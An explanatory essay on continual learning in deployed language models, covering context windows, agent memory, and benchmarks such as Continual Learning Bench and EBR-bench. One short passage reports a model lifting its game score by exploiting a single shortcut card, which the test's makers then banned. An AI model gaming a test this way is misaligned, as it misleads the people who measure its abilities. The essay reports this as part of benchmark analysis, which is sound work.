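# Whether language models can learn on the job and work reliably without supervision

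## How a deployed language model works and what it keeps between tasks

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them over the internet. Early customers mostly used them to answer questions and draft text. Many customers now run them as agents, which means that software gives the model tools and calls it repeatedly so that it can repair a program, process a refund or compile a sales report with little help from a person.

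People get better at such work by doing it. Researchers disagree about how far a language model can do the same, because developers normally stop changing a model once they release it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer, illustrates the disagreement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of lasting learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. Two months later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems. People also disagree about whether such a system can be left to work unchecked. Both arguments depend on where a deployed model keeps information, and for how long.

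### Tokens, weights and training

Software cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a few digits or a punctuation mark, and each one has a number in a fixed list. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in the list, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the whole computation again. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens a page, so a one-page answer takes about 400 rounds.

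A language model computes its output through a very long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets some of the numbers in that chain, which are called weights. A small model has a few billion weights, and Transformer reports an estimate of about a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each fact or skill, such as knowing the capital of France, is spread across many weights.

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next token. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. The training software calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves it a tiny distance that way. After trillions of tokens, the model continues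 text very well, but it does not yet answer questions usefully, because a question in a document may just as well be followed by another question.

Developers train a model's weights further on a smaller set of chosen material, which is called fine-tuning. They use written examples of good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

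In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program judges the model's work instead of a person. The model makes many attempts at a task whose success the program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding task with tests. Training then shifts the weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. This is a form of learning by doing, but the developer picks the tasks and supplies the checker, and the learning normally stops before any customer's work begins.

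### Why the weights then stay fixed

The developer freezes the model's weights at release. The provider loads identical copies onto many servers, and each copy handles requests from many customers at once. Nothing a customer types changes the weights. Transformer points out, for example, that they stay the same when a user praises an answer in a chat.

There are good reasons not to let a deployed model keep learning. Hostile users could train a public model to produce racist output, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably erode its earlier training, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Because customers share one model, learning a fact about one firm's database would also change the model for that firm's competitors, which would be useless to them at best and a leak at worst. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in the same article, warned that safety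 tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning afterwards.

Some customers do get their own weights. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets a customer train a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen Gemini model. However, someone has to prepare the data and start the training run, since it does not happen automatically as the model works.

### The context window

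Beyond its weights, a model can use only the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The largest windows of Anthropic's current Claude models hold a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the rate above, though accuracy falls as the window fills.

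Suppose a wholesaler runs an agent that prepares reports from its order database. On Monday an employee asks for a list of all orders over $500 and adds that the database stores prices in cents. A price of 1999 therefore means $19.99. The remark about cents becomes about a dozen tokens in the context window and can affect anything the model produces for the rest of the conversation.

A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next, even within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, calls each request for text "independent and stateless". The software around the model therefore sends the whole conversation again each time, with the new message at the end. In a sample request in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the last message asks what line of work the user mentioned, and an earlier message in the same request contains the answer. If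 the software had left out that earlier message, the model would have had no record of the answer.

### Attention and the KV cache

Almost all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, and attention is the part that lets one token affect the processing of another. Attention works the same way in every layer, and a large model has dozens of layers. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes it concisely. Each layer computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine which tokens affect which, and the value is what a token contributes when it affects another.

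To process the newest token, the layer compares its query q with the key k of every token so far. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length d, which gives a score s for each token:

s = (q · k) / √d

It then turns the scores into shares that are never negative and add up to one. A token's share is e^s, where s is its score, divided by the sum of e^s over all the tokens. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The layer then averages the tokens' values, weighted by their shares, and passes the result on. In the wholesaler's case, this is how the word "cents", typed an hour ago and thousands of tokens back, can change the number that the model writes into a database query now.

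The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in the KV cache (for keys and values) instead of recomputing them. The model handles a request in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the decode phase, it produces the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a query, key and value for the new token only, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with everything in the cache. The cache grows with every token. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) gives a figure of about 64 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens for one seven-billion-weight model.

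The cache holds nothing the model has learned beyond what is in the text. The same text and weights yield the same keys and values, give or take rounding, so the software can rebuild the cache whenever it has the text. Rebuilding it takes time and money, but no information is lost.

Providers do not keep the cache for long. By default, Anthropic holds a cached prompt for five minutes, and each use restarts the five minutes; customers can pay more for an hour. The company says it holds cache entries in memory for that period and deletes them promptly afterwards. The transcript of the conversation may well last longer, on the provider's servers or the customer's, but it has no effect on the model until software puts it into a context window again.

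### What makes a model an agent

So far the model only produces text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and the loop belongs to a separate program called the harness. It works like this in the wholesaler's case:

1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the employee's message.
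2. The model generates text in an agreed format that amounts to a request, here a database query for orders with a price above 50,000.
3. The harness runs the query and adds the resulting rows to the context.
4. It calls the model again with the longer context. The model may now request another tool, for instance one that writes a spreadsheet, and the loop goes on until the output is a final answer and requests nothing more.

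Without the employee's remark, the query could easily have selected prices above 500, and the list would have included every order over five dollars.

Long jobs produce more text than the context window can hold, so the harness has to remove some. In compaction, a common method, the model summarizes the conversation and the harness starts a new window from that summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the new window also includes the five files the agent opened most recently. Nobody can be sure which details later steps will need, so the hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps a full log of each session outside the window, and the harness can retrieve what a summary left out. In a simpler harness without such a log, a detail like the remark about cents could be lost by Monday afternoon.

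External memory consists of records, such as notes in a text file, that are stored outside the model and put back into its context when needed. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool with which the model generates requests to create, read, change or delete files. The customer's application carries out these requests on storage that the customer controls. Whenever the tool is on, Anthropic's system adds an instruction to check the stored files before doing anything else. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory for Claude Code, instruction files that users write and notes that the agent writes from their corrections. The harness loads both at the start of every session.

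### From Monday to Tuesday

After the session ends on Monday evening, the KV cache is gone within minutes or hours, and the weights are the same as they were that morning. The employee's sentence may remain in a transcript. Its effects remain in the correct spreadsheet and perhaps in a saved query with 50,000 in it.

On Tuesday someone asks for all orders over $800. If the harness keeps no notes, the agent starts from an empty conversation. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, said that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The agent may still get the list right if it can infer that prices are stored in cents from a column name such as "price_cents", Monday's saved query, or a box of paper clips priced at 1999. But it will have to work this out again on Wednesday, and if the evidence is thin, it may repeat a mistake that a person has already corrected.

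Notes can help the model on Tuesday if three things happen. First, a person or program must have written the fact down on Monday. Claude Code does not save a note after every session; the model decides what may be useful later. As Anthropic puts it in the blurb for an engineering post on agent memory, the model has to "decide what's worth remembering before it knows what's next". Second, the note must reach the context window on Tuesday. According to Anthropic's documentation, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own notes are loaded at the start of a session. Third, the model must act on the note. According to the same documentation, notes are treated as context rather than enforced settings, so a clear note makes the right query likely but does not guarantee it.

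Some systems tidy the notes between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences and reorganises the stored notes. This could record the fact about cents even if the agent failed to do so on Monday. The result is still text in a file, and the model's weights don't change.

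A human clerk who heard the same remark on Monday would probably have remembered the fact without deciding to. She would likely also have remembered who told her and how odd the first list had looked, begun to suspect that the shipping fees are in cents too, and started checking units before sending anything out. After a few months she would be faster at the whole job, in ways she could not fully write down. Clerks do forget things, which is why they keep notes, and when they resign, the firm has only what they left on paper. The agent starts every morning with vast general knowledge, but all it has about the firm is whatever the firm's files happen to contain.

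How much this matters is debatable and depends on three questions. Can such a system get better at a job by doing it, when what it keeps from one day to the next is mostly text that a person or software chose to store? Is it reliable enough for its results to take effect without anyone checking them? And where it falls short in either respect, is the cause the transformer architecture, current hardware or current training methods, or could better notes and better harnesses fix the problem?

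## What counts as learning on the job

Researchers call lasting improvement from experience "continual learning", but they disagree about what the term covers. A clerk who remembers that the database stores prices in cents has learned something, but it is less clear whether an agent with the same fact in a notes file has.

The older use concerns weights alone. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, trace it to work from 1989 on catastrophic forgetting. Since 2023, researchers have also built agents that keep lessons as text and reuse them while the weights stay frozen. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a formula that covers both:

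(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness keeps between tasks, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that uses all three to update θ, s or both. When the weights are frozen, only s changes.

An agent that writes down a falsehood also fits the formula, so a useful definition needs conditions that someone can check:

1. The improvement comes from the system's own experience. If the wholesaler deletes everything the agent kept from Monday and it does just as well on Tuesday, Monday taught it nothing.
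2. It lasts beyond the task, so the agent still gets prices right in a new session.
3. It carries over to later tasks. The remark about cents came up over a list of large orders, but it should also help with a report on average prices.
4. It spares earlier abilities. The agent should still write spreadsheets as well as it did before.
5. It gives way when facts change. If the firm switches to storing dollars, the agent should stop dividing by 100.

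People don't meet all of these perfectly either, since skills fade without practice. The conditions are matters of degree.

Some jobs don't require continual learning. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a setting in which the best agents "never stop learning". Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, give a checkers program that has solved the game as an example of a system with nothing left to learn. They list four reasons why most deployed systems do need to keep learning. The system's own actions change its surroundings, the surroundings also change on their own, the people in charge change their goals, and situations arise that training didn't cover. A wholesaler's agent would probably face all four within a year.

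### What continual learning is not

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in the context window, with the weights unchanged. The remark about cents works this way on Monday. According to Zhao and colleagues, in-context learning supports continual learning only when something brings the experience into later contexts.

Retrieving documents is different from learning on the job. An agent that can search the firm's handbook has more information than one that can't, but if nobody edits the handbook, the agent has no more information on its hundredth day than on its first. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, 2026) compares a baseline agent without memory, which had a fixed set of documents, with an agent whose software turned each finished episode into short rules, based on either a correction or a verdict of success or failure. Both agents look things up, but only the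 second looks up rules drawn from earlier work.

Tablan also had Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 read each other's accumulated rules, and each model beat its own baseline. A model can therefore use lessons from another model's work to improve, so "own experience" has to mean the experience of the whole system, including its memory.

Behdin and colleagues use the term "train-then-fix" for periodic retraining, in which the developer freezes a system, waits until it performs badly, and trains it again. Plain capability is useful, but it isn't learning on the job because it requires no experience of the job. For example, a stronger model might guess from the column names on the first morning that the wholesaler's prices are in cents.

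### Five hard cases

The table applies the five conditions to cases near the edge of the definition.

| Case | Own experience | Lasts | Carries over | Spares earlier abilities | Gives way to new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very long conversation | Yes | Until the conversation ends | Within the conversation | Yes, though a full window lowers accuracy | Possibly; old and new facts sit side by side |
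| An agent with a notes file | Yes, if the notes come from its work | Yes | If the note is loaded and used | Mostly, though a bad note can mislead | If something corrects the note |
| A person with amnesia and a notebook | Yes | In the notebook | For whatever he wrote down | Yes | If he corrects the notebook |
| A model fine-tuned each night | Yes, if the training uses the day's work | Yes | Probably | At risk | After enough new examples |
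| A new release trained on last year's user logs | Only mixed with everyone else's | Yes | Probably | If the developer tests for it | At the next release |

People disagree about whether a long conversation counts as learning on the job because they disagree about how long the learning has to last. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories. Another post, *Or: When Memories Get Good*, proposes that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together function like learning on the job. It seems reasonable to require that the learning last as long as the job does. A conversation that stays open for a two-day assignment meets that standard, but no present context window would hold a record of everything a clerk does in the first year.

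The dispute about notes is mostly about what counts as the learner. Transformer compares a model with stored notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself, and concludes that such a model "can't actually learn from its mistakes". Tablan calls much the same arrangement continual learning. Both can be right, since Transformer is talking about the model alone and Tablan about the model with its memory. The wholesaler pays for the whole system, so it makes more sense to judge that.

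The comparison with Leonard raises a harder problem, because a notebook could meet all five conditions for addresses and passwords and still be useless for a skill he can't put into words. Whether whole jobs depend on such skills, and so require changes to the model's weights, is a separate question.

Nightly fine-tuning is the least disputed case of learning on the job. Behdin and colleagues describe a faster version used for Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Every 1.5 to 2 hours, its developers release a model, record which suggestions users accept, and train on that data. This kind of training may fail the condition of preserving earlier abilities, because it can cause catastrophic forgetting. In-context learning can also cause forgetting. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found more of it with in-context learning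 than with weight updates on an adversarial task.

*Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and other embodied systems, describes a loop in which developers log successes, failures and human takeovers, update the model offline, test it on old and new tasks, and release it only if it passes. It calls this continual learning. A yearly release goes through similar steps more slowly. Behdin and colleagues say that train-then-fix retraining only delays the problem.

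Timing seems the best criterion. An improvement can count as learning on the job if it happens during the same job. Monday's remark about cents would be one sentence among billions in the training data for next year's model, if it were included at all, and the wholesaler may have changed its database by then.

### How to separate learning from ability

A score that rises over a series of tasks does not prove that a system is learning. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 120 series of five linked assignments, and an agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next. When the agents had one try at each, the median pass rate among those that reached a given assignment rose from 50% at the second to 75% at the fifth. This rise may not reflect learning, because each later figure covers only the series in which the agent had passed every earlier assignment, and those may be the ones that suited it.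 Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that isolating what retained knowledge adds would require running the same agents with their memory reset before each series.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built their benchmark around a comparison of this kind. It has six tasks: fixing software, monitoring radio channels, forecasting the course of a disease, querying a database, playing poker and predicting furniture sales. Each task is a series of 12 to 120 problems in one setting, and has to meet three criteria:

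- **Headroom.** Systems must start well below the best possible score, and what they lack must be specific to the task, so that a stronger model can't simply know it already.
- **Shared latent structure.** The problems must have something hidden in common, such as an opponent's habits or the layout of a database, that helps with later problems once a system has worked it out.
- **A learning mechanism.** Earlier problems must yield information that is useful later, for instance through error messages or failed tests.

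These criteria rule out stringing together problems from an ordinary benchmark, where solving one problem doesn't help with the next. Two or three experts in the field also checked whether each task was realistic and whether experience should help with it.

Asawa and colleagues then run each system in two ways. In the stateful run it keeps its experience from one problem to the next, and in the stateless run it meets every problem fresh. Gain is the difference in reward:

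gain = reward with experience − reward without it

A problem that is easy for a system is easy in both runs, so its ability largely cancels out. To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without it) / (maximum reward − average reward without it)

Suppose an agent's average reward is 0.30 without experience and 0.475 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. It has gained 0.175 out of a possible 0.70, a normalised gain of 25%, which is about what the best system on the benchmark achieved. A stronger agent that goes from 0.60 to 0.65 has a higher reward both with and without experience, but a normalised gain of only 12.5%. The stronger agent is the better choice for a firm that wants the work done today, though gain matters more to a firm that expects to keep its agent for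 a long time.

Gain can also be negative. Over 120 hands of poker, one system with a notepad won about 115 big blinds (a unit of stakes) with its notes and about 317 without them.

Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times with experience but only once without, because they reasoned that order can't matter when nothing carries over. But the model's output still varies by chance, so luck in that single run shifts the measured gain. Their error margins for gain on each task are identical to those for reward, so the margins seem to leave out the variation from that single run.

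### Learning and unlearning a database

The database task closely resembles the wholesaler's problem. An agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews in three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. Nobody tells it how the database is organised, and Asawa and colleagues obscured the names, so that "prc" means price and "vrf" marks a verified purchase. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two categories. The database also contains decoys, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

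The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. For question 8, the agent must count the verified purchases in electronics. An agent that has already found the right table and column needs one query and scores 14/15, or about 0.93. One starting fresh might need three and score 0.80. The difference is much larger when a fresh agent gets the answer wrong, which happened often. Much of the gain on this task therefore came from fewer wrong answers, and less of it from fewer queries.

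After question 20, the database changes. This is concept drift, a change in the environment that makes earlier knowledge wrong. Some changes are easy to notice, such as a renamed table, because a query that uses the old name should fail. Others are harder to spot. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one, so an agent that relies on its earlier knowledge can still query the old column and get a plausible but outdated number.

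The agent should discard only what is outdated, so it has to drop the old price column but still remember which tables hold electronics. Asawa and colleagues report that systems often kept early mistaken assumptions even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

In the radio task, the agent uses 90 scans to map the channels in use. Transmitters fall silent for long stretches, so a channel missing from the latest scan usually still belongs on the correct map. An agent that trusts only the newest evidence will therefore do badly.

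### Stability and plasticity

Researchers call these competing demands stability, which is keeping and reusing what earlier experience taught, and plasticity, which is taking in something new. Asawa and colleagues divide normalised gain into a part for each, according to a problem's position in the series. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions, when the system has only older experience to use. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems.

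A stability figure can depend on very few problems. Suppose the agent with a normalised gain of 25% got that score on the database task, where its gains over 40 questions add up to 7 points. If each half of the task counts as one set of conditions, only questions 1 and 21 can count towards stability, and the agent has no experience to reuse at question 1. If it gained 0.4 points on question 21, stability would account for about 1.4 percentage points of the 25 and plasticity for the other 23.6.

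The labels also describe where a failure happened better than they explain why. In the disease task, one agent found that the data in its fifteenth study lacked the variables it needed for 28 of 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had covered those variables, but the agent gave all 28 groups the same estimate and earned almost nothing. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity, although the agent's mistake was to ignore what it had already seen.

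An agent forecasting furniture sales showed poor stability. After one year's feedback, it concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. A year later, it decided it had guessed too low, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. It responded to feedback both times, but let each new result outweigh everything it had already seen of the New York market.

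## Learning from the context window and from stored notes

The weights stayed frozen in every system that Asawa and colleagues tested, so whatever those systems learned had to reach the model as text. A model's output depends on its weights θ and on its input. For a current problem x, a system without experience draws its answer y from the probabilities

p(y | x; θ)

and a system with experience draws it from

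p(y | x, h; θ)

where h is whatever the harness has kept from earlier problems. The function is the same in both cases and only the input has grown. Suppose h contains a query for a price, the result 1999, the answer "$1,999" and a verdict that the answer was wrong. When the model writes its next price query, attention gives those tokens some share, and a query that divides by 100 becomes more probable. Nobody has to state the rule, because the failed attempt and the verdict may be enough to suggest it.

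Tencent and Fudan University built a test with a similar name, CL-bench, which measures a simpler ability. It puts invented legal systems or game rules into the context and checks whether a model can reason with them, according to a page on the test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Continual Learning Bench is harder in one respect, since the system has to find out the rules through its own attempts.

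### Five ways to keep experience

Suppose an agent on the database task discovers at question 3 that electronics prices are in cents. Asawa and colleagues tested five designs, which would handle the discovery differently:

1. With full history, the harness adds every query, result and answer to one long conversation and sends all of it again with question 4. It drops text only if the conversation outgrows the context window.
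2. With automatic compaction, which Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent Codex both use, the fact about cents survives if the summary of earlier work mentions it.
3. With a notepad, the model updates a set of structured notes at every turn, and the harness inserts them at the start of the next step. The model has to judge what is worth a line.
4. With Mem0, a separate memory product, software extracts short statements from each step and stores them. At every new step it retrieves the ten that seem most relevant, so the fact about cents helps at question 30 only if it ranks among those ten.
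5. With ACE, short for agentic context engineering, the system keeps a "playbook" of lessons, updates it after each finished problem and supplies it with the next one.

Keeping the full history loses nothing, but the text grows quickly. If each of 40 questions adds 5,000 tokens and the harness calls the model once per question, the last call contains 200,000 tokens and all the calls together contain 4.1 million. With 2,000 tokens of notes in place of the history, the total would be about 280,000. The prices differ much less than the token counts, because providers charge less for cached text and writing notes also costs money. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a full pass through the benchmark cost $30.4 with full history and $31.5 with a notepad.

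### Results on Continual Learning Bench

Across the six tasks, the best normalised gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history. The table shows the two models that Asawa and colleagues paired with the most designs. The Codex figures come mostly from single runs, and the others from five runs per task.

| Design | Gain, GPT-5.4 | Cost | Gain, Sonnet 4.6 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.4 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
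| Compaction (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | $27.2 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.3 | not tested | |
| ACE | 8.6% | $62.8 | not tested | |

ACE cost more than any other system and gained less than most. Mem0 matched full history on gain with the same model, although its total reward was lower. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained more than full history (9.4% against 6.2%). These results support a narrower claim than Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The choice of model also mattered at least as much as the choice of design, since the gain from full history ranged from 6.2% to 25.4% across five models.

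The leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain with the company Snorkel AI makes the ranking look even less certain. In late November 2026 it listed the same 12 systems, none using a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show how Anthropic's later Claude Fable models would do. But some figures had changed. Claude Code was now level with full history at 24.1%, the notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 had doubled to 15.6%, and Mem0 was ahead of full history with that model, at 22.4% against 18.9%.

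How well each system performs also depends on the task, which averages hide. On the database task, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 achieved 43.6% of the possible gain, compared with about 25% for the same model with full history and 11% with a notepad. On the radio task, full history with GPT-5.4 added 26.4 points over 90 scans, while ACE added 0.02. ACE's list of lessons may be poorly suited to recording exact frequencies. Yet ACE earned the highest reward of any system on the software task.

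Some systems did worse with experience than without it, most clearly in the poker task. Each opponent in that task follows a fixed rule. One calls every bet, one folds too readily and one bets loosely, and two of them return later in the series. A player who knew the opponents' rules would win about 9.5 big blinds a hand. The best system won about 2.9, and five of the 12 won less with experience than without. Chance could explain three of those five drops, but the other two are too large. The notepad system described earlier won about 200 fewer big blinds when it kept notes, and Gemini 3 Flash won about 95 with its full history and 197 without it.

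Asawa and colleagues blame memory modules for introducing false generalisations and outdated beliefs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash had no memory module, only the transcript. A single poker hand can mislead: a sensible bet can lose to a lucky card, and a sound conclusion about an opponent who never folds leads to losses against one who does. A full record contains the evidence that would correct such mistakes, but the model still has to weigh it properly. The model that swung from forecasting flat furniture sales to forecasting rapid growth also had data from the earlier years.

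The benchmark probably favours keeping the full history, since its longest series has only 120 problems. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments last longer. An agent that worked for the wholesaler for a year would have to discard or summarise most of its transcript, so the compaction and retrieval results may better indicate how well it would perform.

*SCLATE* (2026), which describes a platform for training and testing agents that learn, reports more favourable results for memory. It compares ten combinations of harness and memory across ten models over 346 rounds of work. Every combination with memory beat the same harness without it, for every model. But when a harness already had its own memory, adding a separate memory system lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. So keeping some record of past work usually helps, but specialised memory software often adds little to a simpler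 record.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

When a working agent makes a mistake, a customer may complain, or a supervisor may fix it and show what the agent should have done. The agent rarely gets a score for every answer. Tablan tested how much a frozen model can learn from this kind of feedback, using 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. A second language model played the customer, and the agent could search about 700 policy documents. The agent passed a task if the bank's database ended up in the correct state.

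Each agent made four passes through all 97 tasks. The baseline agent kept nothing between attempts, while the two learning agents could store one rule after each attempt, in the form "when this happens, do that". One learning agent received only a verdict of success or failure, and the other also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

Mistral Large, the weaker of the two models, passed 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 24.8% without memory and 39.7% with corrections; Tablan did not test it with verdicts. These averages include the first round, when the memory was empty or nearly empty. With corrections, Sonnet 5 passed 26 of the 97 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, while its results without memory stayed flat.

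Mistral Large learned more from corrections than from verdicts alone. Of the 84 tasks it never solved unaided, it solved 22 after corrections and five after verdicts. It repeated its successes more reliably with verdicts, though, passing the same task on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% with corrections. Perhaps a model can more easily repeat a method it has already carried out successfully than one it has only been shown.

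The agent saw the solution to each task before meeting the same task again, so it may have just memorised the answers. Tablan replies that the agent stored rules about types of situation instead of answers, that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that a different model could use the rules. This is a fair defence against the memorisation objection, but it leaves open whether lessons from one task help with another. The first round provides some evidence on this, because by the time the agent reached the last tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the others. Yet with Sonnet 5 it passed 26 tasks in that round, against 22 for the baseline, which Tablan treats as no real difference.

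Tablan attributes this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. Even so, the study shows learning only about cases that recur. That would help the wholesaler more with a kind of refund that comes up every week than with a new one. The feedback was also always correct, unlike a real supervisor's, and each condition ran only once. Tablan and the other authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

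*Continual Learning Exam* found that feedback helped less across a wider range of office work. An agent that failed an assignment could read a diagnosis of its errors and resubmit once. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, this raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though some of that gain may come simply from having a second attempt. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of assignments, and it completed all five assignments in only 23.3% of the series.

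### Whether lessons carry over to other tasks

Testing whether experience carries over requires knowing that the earlier tasks contained something useful. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled sequences in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. It compares these with ordinary sequences, where any overlap is accidental, across programming, online research and language reasoning. The controlled sequences separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which did little to distinguish them. A lack of improvement on unrelated tasks, as in Tablan's first round, is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't transfer what it learns.

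A stored instruction that helps an agent with one family of tasks can also hurt its performance on another if the agent reads it every time. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a code-repair agent that works on several families of tasks over 12 rounds and tests each instruction by running code before storing it. In one comparison using the same stored instructions, retrieving only those from the matching family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

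In a larger comparison of 27 sequences, the agent with separate memories scored 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with the shared memory therefore scored slightly lower, by 0.008, than the one that never updated its memory. The wholesaler's agent could have the same problem if it applied a rule about cents to a supplier's price list in dollars.

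### Learning an unfamiliar game

Games offer a cleaner test, because designers can make sure nobody has seen them before. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to work out by playing what the controls do and what the goal is, then apply this on later levels. This tests learning within a session, since the player doesn't need to remember anything after the game ends.

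*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows 4,786 small programs that an agent wrote to work out moves in a game, across 689 changes of level. The agent kept all its knowledge, including these programs, as files in a directory. When the level changed, it typically kept the rule it had learned but discarded the program that had established it, then wrote the rule out again in a new program. Rewriting separated what is always true of the game from what was true only of the last level. The agent played worse when it kept using old files that were no longer accurate.

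Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a longer game to test whether notes help over many hours. Models play an obscure card-based board game ten times. Each playthrough has up to 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The score is the better of the last two playthroughs. The harness compacts the conversation several times per playthrough, so specific facts survive reliably only in a folder of notes. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the same model's score when it gets only two playthroughs, both of which count.

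In July 2026 this difference was around zero or negative for the models tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Some of the improvement may come from changes Epoch made to its setup during those months, but Epoch also reports that stronger models took better notes. These results are probably the best evidence so far that learning from notes improves as models do, and they are newer than any on Continual Learning Bench's leaderboard.

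A high score in this game doesn't always mean what the designers intended. Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra jumped because it learned to exploit one card that lets players skip much of the game's planning. The best human player had used the same trick. Epoch has since banned the card because it wants to measure broader learning than the discovery of one shortcut.

### Why a longer context is not always better

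Models become less accurate as the context gets longer, which is a drawback of keeping the full history in a larger window. One likely reason is that tokens compete for a fixed total of attention. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0. The relevant token's share is e¹⁰ divided by the sum of e¹⁰ and the number of other tokens. That is about 73% among 8,000 other tokens and about 2% among a million. Real models do better than this because they have many layers and can learn to score relevant tokens higher, but each added token still increases the competition.

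*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most lost accuracy gradually, by about the same amount each time the length doubled. Beyond that, the models diverged. Some lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens. But when the length doubled from 128,000 to 256,000, GLM-4.7, an open model, fell from 30.1 points to 7.0, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points. The size of a model's advertised context window is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the model can use.

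A fact's position in the text also affects how accurately models use it. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of options. All three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the text, even when the text was no longer than 16,000 tokens. In a conversation that lasts all day, a remark from mid-morning would be near the middle.

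According to *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did quite well on inputs of 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed as the questions became harder. Learning from experience often requires combining many scattered facts, which is harder than finding a single stated one. For example, a model has to combine evidence from dozens of hands to see that a poker opponent folds too often.

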